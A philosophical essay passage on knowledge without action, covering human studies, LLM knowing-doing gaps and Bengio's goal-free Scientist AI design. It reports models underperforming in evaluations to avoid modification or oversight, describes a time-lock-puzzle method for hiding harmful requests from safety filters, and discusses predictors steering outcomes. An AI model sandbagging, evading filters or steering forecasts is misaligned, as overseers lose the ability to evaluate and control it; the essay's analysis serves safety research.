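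Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, used the term *goal neglect* for cases in which people disregard a task requirement they have understood. In one of their tasks, pairs of letters and numbers flash up in quick succession. According to *Binet's Error*, people have to read out the letters on one side only, ignore the numbers, and change sides when a certain cue appears. The researchers check beforehand that everyone understands and remembers these rules. Some people then disregard a rule that they can still state.

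In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) measured how closely such failures correlate with intelligence. They gave 88 adults two computer tasks, each with five rules about which key to press for which display. Before starting, participants had to say how they would respond in every situation. If they made a mistake, the researchers corrected them and asked about all the rules again. During the tasks, each display stayed on the screen for two seconds.

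The researchers counted a rule as neglected when a participant responded correctly to less than a quarter of the displays that called for it. Participants neglected 28% of the rules, but in 65% of these cases they could still describe the rule correctly at the end.

Scores on these tasks correlated at 0.57 with scores on a standard test of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.) More traditional memory tests, such as repeating a list of digits, correlated with fluid intelligence at between 0.35 and 0.45, although the difference between 0.57 and the highest of these could have been chance. When the researchers left out every rule that a participant couldn't describe afterwards, the correlation was still 0.57, so forgetting the rules doesn't explain the correlation.

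Lack of effort doesn't explain it well either. In earlier experiments by Duncan's group, people were more likely to neglect a rule if the instructions had described more rules, even when they knew the extra rules wouldn't apply in the current round. Duncan and colleagues suggest that people turn instructions into a mental program that brings up the right rule at the right moment, and that longer instructions make the program harder to build. An unfamiliar puzzle requires the same ability, because the solver has to put together a new series of mental steps.

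This is good evidence that acting on knowledge is part of intelligence. Most participants who broke a rule still remembered it, and people who were worse at following rules they remembered also tended to be worse at abstract puzzles. If Duncan is right that both depend on the same ability, then a test of fluid intelligence partly measures how well people use what they know.

A correlation of 0.57 leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained, and a common cause in the brain could produce it even if neither ability is part of the other. A step in Duncan's mental program can be either a thought or a key press, so his account best fits the more modest version of the claim, that knowledge has to guide something, even if only the next thought.

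### Children who keep to the old rule

In 1996 Philip Zelazo and colleagues reported a similar gap between knowing and acting in young children. Suppose a child has to sort a red circle, and the two target cards show a red triangle and a green circle. The red circle goes with the red triangle in the colour game and with the green circle in the shape game. Three-year-olds play whichever game comes first without trouble. When the experimenter switches from colour to shape, most of them can say where circles go now, but they still put the red circle with the red triangle.

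*Development of reference assignment in children* reports that 5 of 20 three-year-olds managed the switch, compared with 16 of 24 five-year-olds. After the switch, nearly all the children sorted either every card correctly or none. *Stuck in the moment* (Garcia and Dick, 2013) reports that 70% of preschoolers still sorted by the first rule when they were tested on the second again a week or a month later, although the experimenter had told them what to do.

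But the children may know less than they seem to. In 2001 Yuko Munakata and Benjamin Yerys pointed out that the question "Where do circles go?" is easier than the sorting because it doesn't mention colour, whereas a red circle's colour can lead the child to choose the wrong pile. When they asked about cards by both colour and shape, the children answered about as badly as they sorted. Consistent with this, *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* reports that three- and four-year-olds succeed if the cards they sort are all the same colour and differ only in shape.

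So the card game is a weaker case of knowing without acting than it first appears. The child knows the new rule well enough to repeat it but not to apply it to a confusing card, whether in speech or by hand. Ryle's dull chess pupil had the same trouble with his maxims.

### The accountant who couldn't choose a restaurant

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a much harder case in 1985. Their patient, EVR, was an accountant, a happily married father of two, and a leader in his community. Surgery to remove a large tumour from behind his forehead left the lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes damaged.

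Afterwards, according to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, he went through two divorces in two years, drifted from job to job, and went bankrupt in a risky venture with a partner of doubtful reputation. Choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more. Yet *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, a review of such cases, notes that his IQ was still over 130 and that he also did well on tests of planning and control.

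He hadn't lost his social knowledge either. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him made-up social problems and asked him to think of possible responses and predict their consequences. He did at least as well as healthy people.

EVR seems to count against the constitutive claim because his intelligence was intact by the usual measures even though his decision-making had collapsed. A defender could say that the tests missed what he had lost. Duncan argued something similar about frontal patients in general. Many IQ tests rely heavily on knowledge acquired long ago, so a high score can hide a loss of fluid intelligence. That may well be true of some patients, but it fits EVR less well because he also did well on several tests designed to detect frontal damage.

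Another explanation is that a test supplies most of what EVR lacked. The examiner tells the patient what to do, what counts as success, and when to stop. People choosing a restaurant have to decide for themselves whether price matters more than distance and when to stop comparing. The review suggests that such patients can manage tasks with clear rules but struggle when there are none.

Studies of a gambling game give some idea of what is missing. Players draw cards from several decks, some of which give large rewards but even larger losses over time. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, another review, describes how patients with damage like EVR's kept choosing the bad decks. They might have cared too much about rewards or too little about losses. To find out which, the researchers made a version in which the losses came at once and the rewards came later. A patient who cared only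 about rewards should have done well in this version, since the good decks had the bigger rewards. The patients still preferred the bad decks, which suggests that they were insensitive to both future gains and future losses.

EVR easily satisfies the weak form of the claim that acting on knowledge is part of intelligence, because he used his knowledge whenever a test gave him a goal. But he is a problem for anyone who thinks that intelligence requires people to run their own lives by what they know. Most people would probably say that EVR was an intelligent man who made terrible decisions. Aristotle could have said that he kept his understanding, the ability to judge, but lost his practical wisdom, which directs action.

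### Losing the means and losing the drive

Paralysed people also have knowledge that they can't act on, and hardly anyone thinks them less intelligent for it. After a stroke in 1995, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby could move little except his left eyelid. He wrote a memoir by blinking at the letters he wanted as an assistant recited the alphabet.

Bauby still had the disposition to act. He used the first means anyone gave him, and his knowledge guided every blink. In goal neglect, by contrast, the person is able to press the key but doesn't follow the rule they know. The constitutive claim can therefore treat the two cases differently without special pleading, as long as it concerns what a person is disposed to do and not how much they get done.

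In a rarer condition, people keep their abilities but lose the drive to use them. In 1984 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three patients with damage to the basal ganglia, deep in the brain. The patients could move but did almost nothing when left alone. When someone prompted them, they became active again and showed normal intellectual abilities.

These patients are closer to a mind without goals than EVR is, since he wanted things but pursued them badly. They fit the weak form of the claim, because a prompt was enough to get them to use their knowledge, but they are a problem for the middle form, because they pursued almost nothing unprompted. If they were still intelligent between prompts, as their test results suggest, the weak form describes human intelligence better than the middle form does.

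### Working out the right button and pressing another

A language model depends on prompts too, so the interesting failures happen after it has been given a goal. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied one such failure in Gemma 2, a family of small and medium-sized models from Google. The model had 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from a set of coloured buttons, without knowing how their average rewards differed.

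A good strategy must balance pressing the buttons that have worked so far against trying the others. The researchers told the model to use a standard rule that scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the model presses it more often. In the version they illustrate, the bonus is 1 divided by the square root of the number of presses, and any untried button comes first.

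| Button | Times pressed | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Green | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Blue | 0 | unknown | no limit | comes first |

In this example the right choice is blue. A model that presses green makes what Schmied and colleagues call a greedy choice, which means it picks the button with the best score among those it has already tried.

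The largest version of Gemma 2 identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. Even when its calculation was correct, it made the greedy choice 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction) and the right one 21% of the time. If a person did this, we would think they had stopped paying attention to their own calculations.

Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller versions by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for the results of their choices. Both did better at the button game, and the smallest tried more of the buttons. In noughts and crosses, the smallest version's average result against an opponent that moved at random rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. The researchers conclude that this training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because they had measured the 87% and 21%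 on the largest model, which they did not train in the button game.

A simpler change also helped. When the researchers made the largest model try every button once at the start, it came close to the ideal strategy. The model could act on what it had learned about buttons it had tried, but it rarely acted on the conclusion that it should try a new one.

### Follow-ups with newer models

Researchers have found versions of the same gap in newer and much stronger models than Gemma 2. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, stopped simulated agents in the middle of their tasks and asked models what to do next. They also asked factual questions about the same moment, such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the 18 systems, chose a correct action 88.4% of the time, and in 85% of its mistakes it had answered every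 factual question correctly.

That second figure is less bad than it sounds, because GPT-6.1 Sol got all the facts right in 94% of cases, leaving few in which it could have made a mistake after misreading the facts. It chose wrongly about 10% of the time when it had the facts right and about 30% of the time when it didn't, so its choices plainly depended on what it knew. The factual questions may also have left out something that mattered. For example, an agent can know that the door is locked and that it has no key, and still go the wrong way because it doesn't know where the key is.

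Li and colleagues constructed cases in which the facts they asked about were enough to determine the right action. They tested fast models that pick from a list of options without writing out any reasoning. Some of these models could read every fact correctly from the agent's history, and could also choose perfectly when they saw only the facts. When they had to do both at once, their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points. Showing them their own answers to the factual questions recovered 15 to 28 of those points. A short program that worked out the action from the same answers was right 96% to 100% of the time. This is a clear failure of integration, because each model could do both parts of the task separately but did much worse when it had to combine them.

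Written reasoning seems to help language models act on what they know. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They estimated the model's belief about its position from its internal activity, and its preferences among positions from its choices. Then they calculated how much worse its move was than the best move given that belief and those preferences. The average shortfall was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall was in the way but still walked into it.

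The first of those averages may be unreliable, because in new positions the estimated preferences predicted only 29% of the moves the model made without reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Part of the apparent gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of what the model preferred.

Knowledge can also produce too much action. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) put four models in charge of ordering stock for an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks, with hidden problems such as port delays and failing suppliers. Each model named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week. Two of them still did worse than a simple rule that ignored every warning sign, although they had spotted the problems slightly sooner than the other two. After a correct diagnosis, they ran out of stock less often than the others, but they seem to have spent more on protection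 than it was worth. Like the machine in the cybernetics example that corrected each error two and a half times over, they used their information consistently but would have done better to ignore it.

Other tests show gaps between stated plans and later decisions. *CivBench* (2026) reports that agents playing the strategy game Civilization VI fail to carry out a substantial share of their written commitments. Wan and Zhu's *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) found that, in simulated laboratories built from real records, Claude Opus 5.5 lost marks even on decisions it had stated in full before it began.

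*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tests whether a model's answers and decisions fit together as if they came from one belief. For the most capable models they did, and a single number per case was enough to reconstruct quite accurately the responses to 16 prompts that asked for different kinds of judgment or decision. But that result concerns separate responses about one case, whereas most of the failures come from long, multi-step tasks, so a model could hold steady beliefs and still lose track of how to act on them.

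### How much of its ability a model uses

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may have it and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities toward a given goal. They measure it as a fraction:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

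Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Choosing at random gives 15 cm on average, full use of the model's measuring ability would give 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16.6 cm. The model gains 1.6 cm over chance out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.8. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measurements allow.

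The researchers estimated full use by testing each part of the job separately. They asked a model to find the height of a single block with an unreliable ruler that it could use any number of times, and recorded its errors. Then they calculated how tall its towers would have been if it had measured just as carefully during the larger job.

Most of the eight models tested did not use their full abilities, although the tasks involved at most five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went on without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about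 them.

This fraction is close to Newell's definition of intelligence as how fully a system uses what it knows, but Everitt and colleagues call it goal-directedness and treat ability as a separate quantity. A model with great ability but a low fraction is very intelligent if "intelligence" means ability, but not if it means the fraction. The measurements are useful under either meaning, but we can't use them to decide which is right.

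Interactive tests measure knowledge and its use together. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of small games without instructions, so players must discover the controls, the rules and even the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth step that one control turned a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never used them together to copy the pattern on the screen. In another, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect that mattered but kept raising the possibility that the game was Tetris.

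ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model has since scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its earlier reasoning. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. Once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person does, although ARC Prize had expected models to go on needing more trial and error.

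So the gap between knowing and doing isn't fixed in language models. But the games have exact rules and definite goals, so they resemble EVR's tests more than his everyday life.

### When the ability serves something else

A person or model may leave an ability unused because they have a different goal, like the chess master who deliberately loses to a child. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cover only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times.

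*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites recent work in which models underperformed during evaluation, arguably to avoid modification or oversight.

When there is a competing motive of this sort, knowledge may still be guiding action, but toward a goal the tester didn't have in mind. Good performance is no more reliable a guide. The same paper warns that a system with the wrong objective may behave helpfully because doing so is useful to it.

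Experiments can sometimes show whether knowing without acting comes from motive or from a failure of integration. If the problem is motive, changing the task's purpose should change the result. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did better but still fell well short of what its abilities allowed. If the problem is integration, simplifying the task should help even when its purpose stays the same. Goal neglect fits this pattern, because people neglect a rule less when the instructions contain fewer other rules. The fast models that chose better once they could see their own answers also fit it.

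### Wang Yangming's reply

Perhaps nobody in these cases really had the knowledge. Wang Yangming (1472–1529), a Chinese philosopher and official, taught that knowing and acting are one. His student Xu Ai objected that plenty of people know they should care for their parents but don't. Wang answered that selfish desires had cut such people off from real knowledge, and that people who don't act don't yet know.

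Wang supported this with an analogy to smell. People who smell something foul are repelled at once, without having to decide to dislike it. A man with a blocked nose may feel no disgust beside the same thing, but only because he hasn't smelled it. Likewise, Wang said, we don't think people know how to be good children just because they can talk about it. Aristotle similarly compared a weak-willed person to a drunk reciting verses, but Wang went further and applied the point to everyone who seems to know what is right and doesn't do it.

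Wang was talking mainly about moral knowledge, and it would be a stretch to read him as saying that a doctor doesn't know medicine while eating dinner. Even for moral knowledge, the reply may use "know" in such a way that no failure to act could count against it, a problem that Aristotle only partly avoided.

The reply becomes testable, and Wang could turn out to be wrong, if people who fail to act also differ in some way we can detect without looking at whether they acted. They might give worse answers to harder questions, draw fewer conclusions from what they say they know, or be less surprised when that supposed knowledge turns out to be false.

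He does well with the card game. When the questions were as confusing as the cards, the children got the questions wrong too, which is independent evidence that they hadn't fully grasped the new rule.

EVR's case is more difficult. He passed Saver and Damasio's harder questions about social life, which suggests that he did know. In a 1997 experiment, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues measured tiny changes in sweating while people played the gambling game. Healthy players began to sweat before they reached for a bad deck. Patients with damage like EVR's lacked this response, and some of them kept choosing the bad decks after they could say which ones were bad.

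The patients are much like Wang's man with the blocked nose. Wang could therefore point to a detectable difference that doesn't have to be inferred from their choices. Whether the patients lacked knowledge is still open to argument, because someone could equally say that they knew the decks were bad and felt nothing about it. Wang would deny that the knowing and the feeling are separate. The experiment can't settle whether he is right, although the patients' correct answers make it more natural to say that they knew and felt nothing.

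The reply that the models didn't really know is least convincing for Li and colleagues' fast models. These models' answers to the factual questions contained everything needed to choose the right action, and a short program could use those answers to choose it almost without error. The models could also choose correctly when they saw only the facts. No harder question remains that would reveal missing knowledge, so insisting that they didn't know would only redefine "know".

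## Whether a capable AI can be built without goals

Some AI researchers want to build a system that has knowledge but doesn't act on it, although people usually want to fix this failure in humans and language models. They hope that a machine with a great deal of knowledge and no goals would be useful and would have no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off. Such a machine would be like the Atlas with a screen attached, so their attempts also test whether a system can have knowledge without goals in practice.

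### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned the assumption that a very capable AI would have to be an agent. His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route. Users can compare alternatives or ignore the advice, and the software does nothing to make them follow it. Karnofsky called this kind of system *tool AI*. A tool and an agent may do the same calculation to find the action that would best achieve some result, but the agent then carries out that action, while the tool only reports it.

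The writer Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools. He argued that companies that let their software act on its own would beat companies that have a person approve every step, because waiting for approval slows a system down. He also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data, calculations and experiments would learn more than one that can't.

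The market has developed as Branwen expected. The first popular chatbots mostly answered questions, but AI companies now train language models to browse the web, write and run code, and finish long tasks, and agents are in wide use. His claim about intelligence is harder to judge from this history. In a 2026 interview with Yoshua Bengio for the podcast 80,000 Hours, the host pointed out that a year or two earlier, models had been extremely knowledgeable but struggled to navigate a web page, and that it took a lot of extra training to change this. That models had knowledge before they had much skill in acting is some evidence against the view that developers can't build one without the other.

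### Three pillars of agency

Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, proposed the best-developed design for a system without goals. He and his co-authors described the design, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They modeled it on a theoretical scientist, who tries to explain the data and doesn't try to change anything. Bengio then founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it.

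In *The Scientist AI*, a white paper from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe three pillars of agency, which Bengio's group had distinguished earlier: intelligence, goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and *affordances* (the actions open to a system). A kitchen scale can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails. They plan to maximize intelligence, which they define as covering learning, memory and reasoning, while limiting the other two. This definition doesn't mention action, so the design assumes the separability view.

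In their white paper, Fornasiere and colleagues count even a slight bias in a system's answers as a preference. Suppose it rains on 30% of days like today. Training with the usual logarithmic penalty for errors pushes a forecaster toward saying 30%. If the designers double the penalty on rainy days, the best forecast becomes 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 46%. The forecaster now leans toward rain for a reason other than the evidence, so they would say it has a preference. This is an odd sort of goal, since the forecaster does nothing to make it rain, but defining preference this way explains why they think an unbiased predictor has no goals.

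### How the system would work

The 2025 design combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose one theory has a 70% chance of being right and predicts that a drug will work with probability 0.9, while the other has a 30% chance of being right and predicts 0.2. The machine should answer 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Using only the likelier theory would give 0.9, which is overconfident. In LawZero's later papers, a *generator* proposes hypotheses and lines of reasoning, and a *predictor* assigns probabilities to them. The generator is allowed to produce misleading arguments because the predictor checks them.

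LawZero would limit goal-directedness partly by changing the training data. People write text for their own purposes, so a model that imitates text may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. LawZero would therefore label every record before training. Measurements, proofs and program outputs would count as facts. Everything else would count as a *communication act*, a record that somebody said something. If a million web pages claimed that the Earth is flat, the system would learn about the people who say so. To explain one of these pages, it would also have to estimate the probability that the Earth is flat, since that is one possible cause of the claim. Users could later ask about the Earth in the form reserved for facts and get the system's own estimate instead of what a person would probably say.

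The other change is *consequence invariance*, which means that training never rewards or penalizes the predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the danger with the example of a footballer in the Brazilian team who wants to make accurate predictions. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly to make that come true. A system rewarded for accurate predictions about the future would have a similar incentive, and Bengio worries that it might seek more computing power or try to make the world easier to predict. The predictor therefore learns only from a fixed set of past data. It can still forecast the effects of its own answers if asked.

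To limit how the predictor can affect the world, its designers let it output only probabilities. A separate program, the *scaffold*, releases or withholds each one. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the predictor gives a probability of 55%. The scaffold then queries it for the probability of serious harm if the user sees that answer and if the user doesn't. Suppose these are 30% and 1%. Releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the scaffold withholds it.

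### A bound on dangerous predictors

A predictor might still acquire a goal by accident while it is learning. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) uses the game of Go to explain why he thinks this is unlikely. Suppose only one move in a hundred is good enough at each turn, and a player needs a hundred good moves to win. A player choosing at random would win with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. He proposes measuring agency by how improbable such success would be without aiming at it, about 664 bits in this case. Predictors that could steer the world toward a difficult goal would be similarly rare among all possible predictors.

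However, computers do win at Go, because their training pushes them toward winning. Rarity protects us only if the training doesn't favour the rare thing. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this into a theorem. They start from an ideal predictor, which gives exactly the probabilities that follow from the data and a neutral set of starting assumptions. A real predictor's *loss* measures how far its answers are from the ideal ones. They call a predictor *dangerous* if using it, even with the scaffold's checks, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set limit. The theorem then says that at every step of training:

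probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

- R_shell is the share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with about the same loss, at whichever level of loss that share is highest.
- C_bad is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss.

Suppose that at most one untrained predictor in a billion is dangerous at any level of loss, and that training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common. Then the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This is because the share of dangerous predictors at each level of loss after training can't exceed the product of these two bounds, so the average over all levels can't either.

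Nearly everything therefore depends on two numbers that nobody can calculate directly. To suggest how small R_shell might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments per user. For this to happen, the predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 moments as safe. If one predictor in a hundred made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

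They say the theorem doesn't assume independence, but without it the figure means little. If one predictor in a million has a general habit of underrating psychological harm, it may make all 10,000 mistakes at once. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a broad habit would increase the predictor's loss, because they require training to include plenty of questions about harm. The higher loss moves the predictor to a different level of loss, but it doesn't make such predictors rare at that level, and R_shell depends on the worst level. A refined version of the theorem helps because it gives little weight to levels that training is unlikely to be at.

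Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful consequences. A sceptic could object that a network might still develop a hidden goal, perhaps because the machinery for pursuing goals also helps it predict people who have them. They reply that, whatever the mechanism, the predictor could cause the harm only by making many coordinated errors about risk, and training penalises those errors. This is a good reply if the errors are large or frequent. But a predictor that was accurate almost everywhere and wrong only where errors would cause harm could have a very low loss. The main open question, which the theorem doesn't resolve, is how common such predictors are among equally accurate ones. They suggest a test in which researchers search for dangerous predictors within a narrow range of loss. If the researchers found many, R_shell would not be small,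 but finding none wouldn't prove that it was.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem concerns only goals that arise inside the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the argument rests on assumptions and isn't an absolute guarantee. The argument doesn't cover misuse of the system, honest mistakes, agents built around the predictor, deliberate attacks, or the interaction of several predictors.

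Measuring danger by the ideal predictor's probabilities leaves another gap. If the data contain no hint that a certain chemical is poisonous, even the ideal predictor will rate it as safe. Bengio and colleagues also point out that many answers, each acceptable by itself, could be harmful together, so somebody has to check the whole series.

Much of the design is still a specification. The paper lists what data labelling must achieve but gives no finished procedure. It also assumes that a predictor will learn to use the factual form properly on subjects such as psychology, where nearly all the data are things people said. When an audience member at his talk asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the system's internal statements would drift from their ordinary meaning.

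### Forecasts that make themselves true

A trusted AI might announce a 5% chance that a bank will fail. Depositors stay calm, and the chance is 5%. If the AI announced 90% instead, depositors would rush to withdraw their money, and the chance would be 90%. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy can't determine which one to give, and a predictor that chose between them would be influencing whether the bank fails.

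LawZero's solution is to use hypothetical questions. The scaffold queries the predictor for what the chance of failure would be if the system announced 5%, then 10%, and so on. Each question has only one right answer, so the predictor does not choose among forecasts. If several forecasts would come true once announced, the scaffold picks one by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the one that leads to less harm. Fornasiere and colleagues admit that answering such hypotheticals accurately is an open problem.

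Bengio and colleagues also consider a simplified case in which a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. Any forecast between 25% and 75% comes true once the predictor announces it. To steer the number to 10, a predictor could forecast "up" at 75% whenever the number was below 10 and at 25% whenever it was above. A fully consequence-invariant predictor can't do this because it has to treat up and down as mirror images. If it pushes the number up at 5, it must push it down just as hard at −5. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, a predictor that always pushed the number back toward zero would meet this condition, since that behaviour is its own mirror image. Full consequence invariance therefore rules out steering toward some targets but not others.

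Asking hypothetical questions moves the choice of forecast out of the predictor, where nobody could see it being made, but it doesn't remove goals from the system as a whole. If the scaffold picks the calmer forecast to save the bank, it is trying to bring about an outcome.

### Choosing what to find out

Branwen's more basic objection is that a system that never chooses what to learn or compute may not become very intelligent. In the interview, Bengio replied that making the best prediction from the available data is a different problem from deciding which new data to collect, and that a good predictor can help with the second problem too. Suppose two theories are equally likely. One experiment would give a positive result 90% of the time if the first theory is true, and 10% of the time if the second is. Running it would remove, on average, about 0.53 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about which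 theory is true. Another experiment would give a positive result half the time under either theory, so it would remove none. The predictor's probabilities are enough to calculate these figures, and it can supply them without having a goal about which experiment is run. A person, or an agent with safety checks, can then run the more informative one.

Choosing what to compute is harder to hand over to someone else, because it happens during the reasoning. In the Scientist AI, the generator selects which hypotheses to consider. If the designers train it to propose hypotheses that improve predictions, it passes Larry Wright's test for goal-directed behaviour, since it makes those proposals because such proposals tend to help. So the Scientist AI would have goals in the sense in which thinking can be a kind of action, but if the design works, it would have none about anything outside its own reasoning.

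That boundary may be difficult to maintain. More computing power would also improve the system's explanations, and getting it means acting on the world. Bengio and colleagues would allow the system to search databases or run code only to reduce its error on the current question, and would forbid any training that rewarded it for other effects. The rule is sensible, but they leave the design of a system that uses such tools to later work, so nobody knows yet how well the rule would hold.

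### From predictor to agent

A short program can turn a good predictor into an agent. We could give the Atlas wheels and a program that queries it for how likely each available turning is to lead to the station. The program takes the most likely one, gives the Atlas the result as input, and repeats the process. Together they would do everything the Courier does, without any change to the Atlas itself.

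Bengio accepts this, and said in the interview that once you have an honest predictor, "you can actually just produce a policy out of it". *AI Safety* (2026) describes such a system. A scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, and the predictor estimates their benefits and harms before the system carries them out.

Anyone with free access to a powerful predictor could therefore build a powerful agent. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict public users to factual questions and forbid questions about what an agent would do. But "How likely is this action to achieve that result?" is a factual question about an action, so the restriction wouldn't prevent the loop. The check for harmful answers might stop some dangerous uses if the harm was foreseeable at each step.

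By 2026 Bengio himself planned to turn the Scientist AI into an agent. According to the interview's host, Rob Wiblin, the biggest practical objection to the Scientist AI had been that the world wants agents and it isn't one. Bengio's answer is to use the same neural network to predict which action would achieve the user's goal and how likely that action is to cause harm. He warns that if developers trained the agent separately, it might discover actions that the harm check wrongly approves, much as people find prompts that get round a chatbot's safety training. Training both parts together would let developers keep the agent away from cases where the check is unreliable. The network would also estimate how uncertain its answers are, and the system would reject an action if the uncertainty was too high.

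Bengio says the same kind of mathematics shows that this agent has an extremely small chance of achieving a difficult and harmful goal of its own. The 2026 paper does not prove this, because it explicitly excludes agents built on the predictor, and LawZero describes such agents as current research. Turning the predictor into an agent also gives up some of its original appeal, because safety no longer comes from having no goals. It depends instead on which goals people give the agent and on whether the harm check works.

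### Whether one system can judge for another

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to argue that such checks have limits. They consider a powerful, untrusted language model and a filter meant to block harmful prompts before they reach it. The filter has to be faster than the model, since otherwise people could use the filter's technology in place of the model.

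The main proof uses *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to make but slow to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle, then hides the puzzle in the seemingly random choice of words in an innocent-looking prompt. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter doesn't run long enough to distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. A filter that blocked every prompt of this kind would also block the innocent ones. In another result, a model produces harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model.

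Ball and colleagues apply this to the Scientist AI. They argue that if it is less capable than the agent it guards, it will miss some dangers, and they ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent if the Scientist AI is equally capable. They add that sometimes the only way to judge how harmful an action would be is to carry it out, which they take to imply a need for agency.

Their results prove that some models can't be made safe by any such filter, but not that this is true of every model, and they acknowledge that the model in their main proof is contrived. Bengio agrees that a fully adversarial contest is hopeless for the filter, which is one reason he wants to train the agent and the filter together. A partial answer to their question about using the untrusted agent is that recognising a dangerous plan can be much easier than coming up with a good one, so a trusted system might be able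 to check work it couldn't have done itself. Bengio expects a guardrail to need less computing power than a full agent for a similar reason, though he also warns that a clever agent could defeat a much simpler guardrail.

Despite its title, the paper doesn't support the constitutive claim. By "judgment" it means telling harmful text from harmless text, which is a kind of knowledge. The proofs show that one system can't always supply the judgment that another lacks, but a single system could have both intelligence and judgment and still pursue no goals. The point about having to carry out an action comes closer to supporting the claim, but someone else could carry out the action and report the result to the predictor.

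### A definition or a ceiling

If LawZero builds the predictor and it works as planned, it would count as intelligent under the weak form of the constitutive claim but probably not under the middle or strong forms. Putting it inside an agent would make it part of something intelligent under the middle form, but still not under the strong form.

If the claim is only a definition, these verdicts don't change what the machine can do. A correct method for making a toxin is just as dangerous when it comes from a system we don't call intelligent, and a correct diagnosis is just as useful. If a government regulated only "intelligent" systems and used the middle form as its definition, it would exempt a predictor that anyone could turn into an agent with a short program.

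The claim matters much more if it is about what engineers can build. It then predicts that a system without goals can't get past a certain level of understanding, however much data and computing power it has. This prediction is more interesting than the definition because it could turn out to be false.

There is little evidence that an AI without goals would be limited in how capable it could become. Today's strongest models were all trained with reinforcement learning, but this may only reflect what companies wanted to sell. Wiblin asked whether a Scientist AI would be incompetent at practical tasks, as earlier language models were. Bengio answered that it could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. Experiments on learning without acting make that plausible.

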